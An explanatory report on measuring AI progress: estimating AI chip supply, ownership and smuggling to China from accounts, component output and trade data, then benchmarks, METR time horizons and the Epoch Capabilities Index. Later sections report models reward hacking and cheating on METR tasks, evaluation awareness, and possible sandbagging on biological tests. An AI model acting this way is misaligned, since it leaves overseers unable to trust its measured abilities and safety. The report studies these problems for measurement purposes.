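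Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI models that includes training compute. Since 2024, the confidence label on an estimate has stood for a 90% interval, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The label matters most for closed models from 2026, because an estimate based on guesses of chip count and training time can easily be off by a factor of several. A regulator whose rules apply above a fixed amount of training compute can use data-centre estimates to see which companies could plausibly exceed that threshold, but it needs the developer's own records to establish that a particular model has done so.

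## Estimating chip supply from company accounts, component output and trade records

Satellite images reveal chips only after someone has built a data centre for them, and the known sites still hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Company accounts, factory output and trade records cover chips before they reach a data centre. These records include the chips that end up in small or hidden sites, so they can be used to estimate a world total, though they reveal less about where each chip went.

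Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits of nearly all leading AI chips on silicon discs called *wafers* and cuts the wafers into pieces. *Advanced packaging* joins these pieces to stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a fast memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of this packaging. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers. About half of Nvidia's chips go to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

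| Stage | Public record | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Google's design partner Broadcom | Quarterly |
| Wafers | TSMC's total revenue, and its revenue by production process | Monthly for the total, quarterly for the split |
| Packaging | No company figure, only analysts' estimates of capacity | Mostly once a year |
| Memory | Accounts of SK Hynix and Micron, and South Korean chip exports | Quarterly for accounts, about every ten days for exports |
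| Servers | Customs statistics | Monthly |
| Buyers | Capital spending, and occasional statements about chips | Quarterly for spending, irregular for chips |

### From revenue to chips

Few designers publish how many chips they sell, but listed companies have to publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a free database that goes back to 2022, uses revenue to estimate sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, and AMD, a much smaller rival. For each type of chip in each quarter,

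$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{AI hardware revenue} \times \text{share from this chip type}}{\text{average price}}$$

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Computing made up $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Analysts at Epoch AI subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divide the rest among chip types using what executives tell investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips for the quarter to January 2025. Prices come from press reports and analysts. The assumed 2025 price range for the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) is $22,000 to $30,000.

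Suppose a designer earns $40 billion from AI hardware in a quarter, and 80% of that, or $32 billion, comes from its newest chip. It sold about 914,000 of those chips if the price was $35,000 each, or about 1,067,000 if the price was $30,000. Assuming a price 14% lower therefore raises the estimate by 17%.

An error in the revenue split can have a smaller effect on the compute estimate. Suppose the other $8 billion comes from an older chip that costs $25,000 and does 40% as much computing. If the newest chip earned 70% of the revenue instead of the assumed 80%, there would be 114,000 fewer new chips and 160,000 more old ones, and total compute would be about 5% lower.

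The split matters more when one generation offers far more compute per dollar than another. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Google's TPU chips, mainly about how fast production moves from one generation to the next. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their combined compute by 36%.

Each input has a range instead of a single value. The model randomly draws a value for each input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times to get a median and a 90% interval. Most intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median.

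AMD's accounts are harder to use because they combine AI chips with ordinary server processors. The company disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates quarterly revenue from that figure and from remarks about new products. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2025 is $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. AMD's main AI chips then cost somewhere between $10,000 and $20,000, so the company could have sold as few as 40,000 or as many as 130,000.

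### What a company disclosure can settle

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates because Nvidia reports the relevant revenue, many analysts and journalists follow its prices, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given shipment totals. He announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by that October. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

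The close match for Hopper is less impressive than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than the analysts intended. Higher prices imply fewer chips, so fixing the bug raised the Hopper estimate, apparently above Nvidia's own total. The analysts then raised their price assumptions slightly, and the estimate ended up almost where it had started.

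It was sensible for the analysts to set the prices using Huang's total, which is better evidence than press reports about prices, but the total could then no longer serve as an independent test of those prices. The error may also come from elsewhere in the model. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split of the accounts gives about $126 billion. He may have rounded, but if the split credits Hopper with too much revenue, raising prices would mask the error in the Hopper estimate and make the Blackwell estimate too low. The Blackwell estimate is indeed 15% below Huang's total.

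Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon, which puts its Trainium chips in its own data centres and doesn't report quarterly revenue for them. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had started from two large sites, where it now counts about 1 million, and scaled up by guessing how many chips were elsewhere. On 5 February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, cutting its estimate by 44%. If the site counts are right, the two sites held about 70% of the chips, not the 40% implied by the old estimate.

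Some Chinese chips are better documented than Amazon's. The designer Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units in 2025, and Epoch AI only had to subtract about 7,000 small chips for other uses. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. The gap matters because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper.

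The companies in the database had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Epoch AI thinks the chip designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's stock. Not all of the 20 million were running, because chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server maker. Assembly and installation may take weeks or months more.

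### Checking sales against components

Each AI chip needs a certain amount of silicon, packaging and memory. If the estimated sales would have required more of these than factories produced, the estimate must be too high. Epoch AI makes this comparison for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for 2024 and 2025. For packaging, which TSMC also does on wafers, the calculation is

$$\text{packaging wafers} = \frac{\text{chips}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{yield}}$$

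where yield is the share of packages that work.

If 15 packages of the invented chip fit on a wafer and 90% of them work, 914,000 chips need about 67,700 wafers and 1,067,000 chips need about 79,000. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, or 195,000 to 225,000 a quarter. The width of that quarterly range is almost three times the difference between the two wafer counts, so the comparison can't show which price was right. It could still rule out a very bad estimate, such as 4 million chips.

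Companies publish only some of the figures needed to estimate chip supply. TSMC reports revenue for each production process, SK Hynix and Micron have disclosed parts of their HBM sales, and Micron put the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. Analysts provide figures for wafer prices, packaging capacity and each memory maker's market share, and Epoch AI estimates yields from public reports. For example, TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre process was $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Dividing that by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer gives about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000.

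Factories finish wafers weeks before the chips are sold, so analysts have to date wafer demand earlier than chip sales. The FAQ for Epoch AI's dataset gives a lag of 12 weeks for wafers and 8 weeks for packaging and memory, but the longer methodology uses 10 weeks for wafers. With steady sales and a 13-week quarter, a 12-week lag puts 12/13 of the wafers in the previous quarter, and a 10-week lag puts 10/13 there. For 914,000 chips, switching between the two lags moves the wafers for about 140,000 of them from one quarter to another.

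Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly figures because most of these shifts happen within a year. Quarterly figures also depend on how the analysts spread Nvidia's year-end inventory, worth $21.4 billion in January 2026, over the preceding months. They also rely on the assumption that packaging capacity grew linearly between year-end estimates.

In 2025 the four designers used about 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 10% of the most advanced wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. Packaging and memory output are therefore much better proxies for AI chip production than wafer output is.

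Outside estimates mostly agree with these results. JP Morgan put Nvidia's packaging demand in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. Estimates for AMD and Google from SemiWiki, an industry website, also agree, but this is weaker evidence because SemiWiki supplied some of the model's capacity figures.

The share of HBM by value that Epoch AI cannot assign to the four designers fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025. The fall fits reports that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, but the unassigned share also includes every error in the model.

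### TSMC's monthly revenue and South Korea's ten-day exports

TSMC publishes its revenue about ten days after each month ends. TSMC (2025) released the November figure on 10 December, and TSMC (2026) released December's on 9 January. Revisions seem to be rare. The January to May values in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) match those in TSMC's *2026年每月營業額報告* (2026), a later Chinese edition that runs to August. The figures in both editions are unaudited.

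TSMC reports one monthly revenue total for everything it makes, so the figure can't show AI chip sales separately. Epoch AI's component estimates imply that the four AI chip designers accounted for about $15 billion of wafers and packaging in 2025, about an eighth of TSMC's revenue that year (NT$3,809 billion, or roughly $122 billion). In August 2026, revenue was 53% higher than a year earlier. AI chips alone would have had to grow more than fivefold from an eighth of revenue to produce that rise, so other products or higher prices probably explain much of it. The growth rate also jumped from 17.5% in April to 67.9% in June, so a single month is a poor guide to the trend.

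South Korea's customs service is even faster. It reported chip exports of $16.6 billion for 1–10 November 2026 one day after the period ended (The Korea Times, *Exports more than double in 1st 10 days of November*, 2026), and $38.5 billion for the first 20 days on 23 November (The Korea Times, *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November*, 2026). The early totals hardly change afterwards. The country's total exports for 1–20 November 2025 were initially reported as $38.5 billion (The Korea Herald, *Exports log 8.2% on-year gain during first 20 days of Nov*) and were given as $38.4 billion in the comparison a year later.

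Holidays can distort these figures far more than revisions do. WAM's *Korean exports double to US$61.6 billion on robust chip shipments* (2026) reports chip exports of $27.5 billion for the first 20 days of October. The November figure is 40% higher in total but 14% higher per working day, because the November period had 16 working days and the October period had 13. These counts come from dividing total exports by the published daily averages.

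Treating the 20-day figure as two-thirds of the month can also give the wrong total. Multiplying November's $38.5 billion by 1.5 gives $58 billion, but the full month came to about $63 billion. A nowcast should use the ratio of full-month to 20-day totals from past months.

Prices are a bigger problem. Chip exports in November were 3.6 times as high as a year earlier, but Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) points out that the ministry's data don't show how much of the increase came from prices and how much from volume. The data also don't separate HBM from the memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI put worldwide HBM sales at $11.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or about $3.7 billion a month. South Korea exported about $17 billion of chips in November 2025, so HBM was probably no more than about a fifth of the total, even if all of it came from South Korea.

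### Customs codes and re-exports

Taiwan's trade statistics cover chips and the servers built around them. The finance ministry usually publishes preliminary monthly figures within about ten days and may correct them later. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes this as a surge in AI hardware. That is plausible, but the category includes other computers, and the share of AI servers is unknown.

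Customs officials classify goods by what they physically are, using an international list of codes. A bare AI chip is classed with other integrated circuits, a chip mounted on a board may count as a computer part, and a finished server is classed with other computers. Countries can add more detailed codes, but these often differ from one country to another. Analysts still have to guess which shipments contain AI chips, for example by looking for unusually high values per kilogram or for routes between known server factories and data centres.

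The recorded destination may also be only an intermediate stop. Servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia could stay in Malaysian data centres or go on to another country. If analysts add up every country's imports without subtracting re-exports, they count the re-exported servers twice.

Even so, customs data can show roughly where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 dataset that combines customs records with domestic production. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

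Comparing both countries' records of the same trade can reveal suspicious routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. For example, when a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record it as an export to Hong Kong while China records it as an import from Malaysia. The $3.2 billion gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that smugglers moved that amount.

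### Who owns the chips

Revenue shows how much Nvidia sold but not to whom. Epoch AI starts its estimate of ownership from Nvidia's statements to investors, in which the company attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies for most of 2025. Many customers buy through server makers, and Epoch AI assumes the statements include those sales.

Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated individual buyers' shares, mostly for 2024. Epoch AI extends these estimates to 2025 and checks them against capital spending. For example, if Meta had kept its estimated 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of its fast-growing capital spending. This seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. For Oracle, Epoch AI had only one outside estimate, for 2024.

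According to the resulting dataset, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published that share in April 2026 and corrected an error the next day. It had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. Any quoted ownership share should therefore include the date of the dataset version it came from.

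Epoch AI explains that two companies' ownership intervals may overlap even if one almost certainly owns more, because both include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. The dataset doesn't track which country a chip is in. Its "China" category covers chips that mainland companies bought through official channels, and smuggled chips have had a separate category since 30 April 2026.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

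The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. US export statistics can't measure violations, because smugglers disguise their shipments and many Nvidia chips go from Taiwan to Asian buyers without entering the United States.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with indictments and investigative journalism about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that total.

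The larger case involves the server maker Super Micro. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that US authorities arrested a co-founder in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million of servers reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

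After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, the analysts divide the remaining total by the share of smuggling they think has been detected. They assume this share is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure is close to a guess, and halving it doubles the estimate. The median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

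The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found about 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Assumed sales per seller mostly range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and the analysts add an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averages random draws from both methods and gets 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is above those of the separate methods, which are 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging narrows the interval because the errors partly cancel, but both sets of evidence may include some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

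Two other estimates of chip smuggling are public. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
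| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS, including the range of sales per seller. Only Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions uses a substantially different method.

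Shipment records capture a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, around half a per cent of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and considers its findings almost certainly too low. The evidence also appears late. The alleged Super Micro diversions took place in 2024 and 2025, but the arrests came in March 2026.

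Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, and the upper end of its interval implies more than half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is well above the roughly 2 million implied by Epoch AI's figures, partly because ChinaTalk includes computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. US rules generally permit these rentals, which do not appear in Chinese customs data because the chips never enter the country.

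## Tracking capabilities with benchmarks, time horizons and combined indices

Chip counts measure companies' computing capacity, but not the capabilities of their models. Researchers measure those with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Running the same benchmark on each new model produces a time series, and forecasters treat its slope as evidence of how fast AI is improving.

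The slope can also change because testers change the tasks, the software around the model, the scoring rules or which results they publish. Any of these changes can look like a change in ability.

### How a test becomes a data point

METR, a non-profit, publishes the best-known time-horizon series. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes its 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail, which keeps scoring consistent but excludes work that only a person could judge.

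Before a full test, METR connects the model to a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff try harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, pick one that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Software and human reviewers search the runs for *reward hacking*, where a model passes a task without doing it as intended.

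The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails or tasks need repair. METR publishes a result only once the model is public and staff are confident in the estimate. It also skips some models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a value. METR warns that the chart is not a complete record of the strongest models.

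In January 2026 METR changed its task set and its test software at the same time. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. The others were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or had never been near the frontier. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, even though no model had improved. This raised the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR did run old models on the new tasks, whereas the Census Bureau made no equivalent comparison when it changed its survey question.

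### Who publishes the results

| Publisher | Main series | Rhythm | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Scores for their own models and chosen rivals | On release day | None | Some tests are internal |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | As new results arrive | Non-profit, but relies partly on other people's tests | Scores are free to view |
| METR | Time horizons | Irregular | Non-profit, but needs developers' consent to test unreleased models | Code and results are public, some tasks are private |
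| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of dangerous abilities, some before release | Irregular | Government body, with the same need for consent | Test software is open source |
| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI puzzles | Sometimes on launch day | Non-profit that writes and runs its own tests | Withholds the tasks it uses for scoring |
| Artificial Analysis | Combined index of many tests | Soon after major releases | Private company | Shows scores at several settings |

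Most of these series measure general ability, but two newer ones focus on hazards. Concordia AI launched a quarterly tracker in China in 2025 because developers' self-assessments are not standardised and one-off outside tests don't show change over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the tracker, which covers models from 15 developers and four dangers: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker dates from December 2026, so it cannot yet show a trend or a record of revisions. Gray Swan earns money by testing and protecting AI models, and its customers may include companies whose models it tracks.

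Developers' own comparisons need the closest reading. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that it scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, counting the other nine could raise or lower its score by up to 3.7 points. That is too little to reverse the ranking, but the exclusion could account for up to two-thirds of the lead.

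OpenAI also ran the two models at different *reasoning settings*, which control how much computation a model uses to answer. Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra at one of its higher ones. This matters most for OpenAI's claim that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable, because the maximum setting makes a model expensive to run. The commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting but, one setting lower, ties with its rivals at 62. The best score in September was 58, but Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of the index to version 5.0.1 between then and November, so the four-point difference doesn't measure progress.

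Several sites may also show the same evidence. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so the two curves necessarily agree. Epoch's page describes about eight runs per task, while METR now does six, which suggests that a copy's description of the method can be out of date even when its numbers are current.

### METR's time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% success rate. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The measure describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times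 faster than people do.

METR measures how long the tasks take humans by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. Each task typically gets around four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ the model's chance of success, METR assumes that

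$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is a slope. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is one half. A larger slope means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer.

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about two hours. The log-odds of 80% success are $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, which makes it about one fifth as long ($2^{2.31} \approx 5$). On a 20-hour task, the same model would succeed about 35% of the time.

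At 99% success, the formula gives a horizon of three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would heavily affect the result. The three-minute figure may matter more to a hospital or a power company than the 10-hour horizon at 50% success, but the 50% figure is more relevant to someone worried about attackers who can try again after each failure.

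A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model's skills are uneven, so its horizon is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular job.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better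 than METR's method did.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. This tenfold rise in the early part of the chart probably overstates how much the models improved, because most of it lies in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the data rather than a product of the formula.

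Other critics object to the tasks and to how METR timed humans on them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR concedes much of the first point, saying that its tasks need no cooperation with others, few limit resources and very few penalize mistakes. It also says its human times are probably too long, because the testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day.

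If human completion times were all overestimated by the same factor, the estimated growth rate in time horizons would not change. Growth would be overestimated if only the longest tasks had inflated times, because those tasks are used to measure the newest models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's and Google's own figures for real research work to estimate an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Different tasks, rules and models may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work is unsafe.

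### When models outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is *saturated* when its tasks are too easy to tell the strongest models apart. METR warns on its own chart that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Lee explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

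The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, an error range of 5 to 66 hours spans about 16 months of progress, so a forecaster can't tell from one high estimate whether progress has accelerated or the estimate is just noisy.

Cheating caused an even larger spread. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is 19 months of growth at the same pace. METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success measures skill at fooling the scoring program. METR was right to publish all three figures, since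 no single counting rule can show what the model would have done without cheating.

METR's best-known correction was small by comparison. In March 2026 it fixed a mistake in *regularisation*, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

The 80% horizon stays usable for longer than the 50% horizon because it falls on shorter tasks. According to Naam, the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's old chart, was 4 hours, well below the 16-hour limit. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to faulty tests. If 10% of tasks at every length had tests so broken that nobody could pass them, the measured 50% horizon of the invented model would drop from 10 hours to 7.7 hours, while its measured 80% horizon would fall by more than half, from two hours to 54 minutes.

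### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure both the models of 2023 and those of late 2026, because a test hard enough for the new ones gives the old ones zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, links many benchmarks into one scale. Its model is

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared without a test in common, provided that other models' results connect the tests they did take.

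Epoch AI's index uses the same kind of curve as METR's, but estimates difficulty from AI scores instead of the time humans take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks, but its index has no natural unit. A score of 150 is meaningful only by comparison with a model known to have that score, such as GPT-5.

Past scores change whenever Epoch AI refits its statistical model, even if no AI model is retested. Suppose an old AI model scored 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and an estimated difficulty of 4. This puts its estimated ability one unit above the difficulty, at 5. If results from newer models then lower the estimated difficulty to 3.8, the old model's estimated ability falls to 4.8. Such changes are usually small. For example, o1's score is 142.3 in one Epoch AI table and 142.7 in a later one. Tests of forecasting methods still need the scores that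 were available at the time of the forecast.

In the index, moving from 97% to 98% on a benchmark implies about ten times as large a gain in ability as moving from 50% to 51%. A few errors in the answer key of a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore shift a model's estimated ability more than a real improvement would. The index remains useful only if people keep adding harder benchmarks.

According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which would mean the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. That is close to the UK institute's 4.2 months, but the agreement is partly circular because the five-point rule came from the models in METR's sample.

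Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal version of the index. It is a forecast rather than a measurement, because it extends the rule beyond the task lengths for which METR could verify it.

### Faulty tests, leaked answers and different harnesses

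SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repairs to open-source software, was for some time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. OpenAI chose the problems because models failed them, so the error rate may differ for the other 362.

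The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This *contamination* raises scores because a model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the errors partly cancel in the average, but they badly distort the top of the scale. A model that has memorized the original fix may pass a faulty test that a model better at programming would fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

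Keeping tasks private reduces contamination but makes outside checks harder. METR requires companies that host open models not to store its private tasks. Outsiders can rerun METR's analysis from its published results, but they can't inspect every task for faults.

The clearest harness effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. The best result therefore doubled or more than tripled in six weeks, depending on the harness.

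ARC Prize uses the standard figure to compare models, which is sensible for tracking a trend. The higher figure, obtained with a better harness, is more informative for judging danger because a serious attacker would also build a better harness, so anyone monitoring AI risk needs both. METR chooses a harness for each model, which comes closer to measuring the best a model can do, but part of its trend may then reflect better harnesses.

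### Hidden ability and hidden models

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Such a model may act more safely in a test of behaviour than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The new models also did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biological tests. Zvi worries that this is sandbagging, but a small drop could have several other causes. A falling score is therefore no longer enough to show that a model is less dangerous.

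Public series also leave out the strongest systems. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including internal models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

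Even a constant delay can leave public figures well below internal capabilities. If horizons double every four months and a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, the public figure is about 30% below the internal one. The time needed to test the model adds to this gap.

| Problem | Effect on the measured level | Effect on measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Models have seen the answers | Too high | Too high while leaks spread |
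| Tests reject correct work | Too low | Too low near the top of the scale |
| Saturation of an ordinary benchmark | Too low for the best models | Too low |
| Saturation of METR's tasks | Could be wrong in either direction | Mostly noise |
| Developers pick flattering tests | Too high | Small if they always pick in the same way |
| Weak harness | Too low | Too high when testers switch to a better one |
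| Models hold back in tests | Too low | Too low if newer models recognise more tests |
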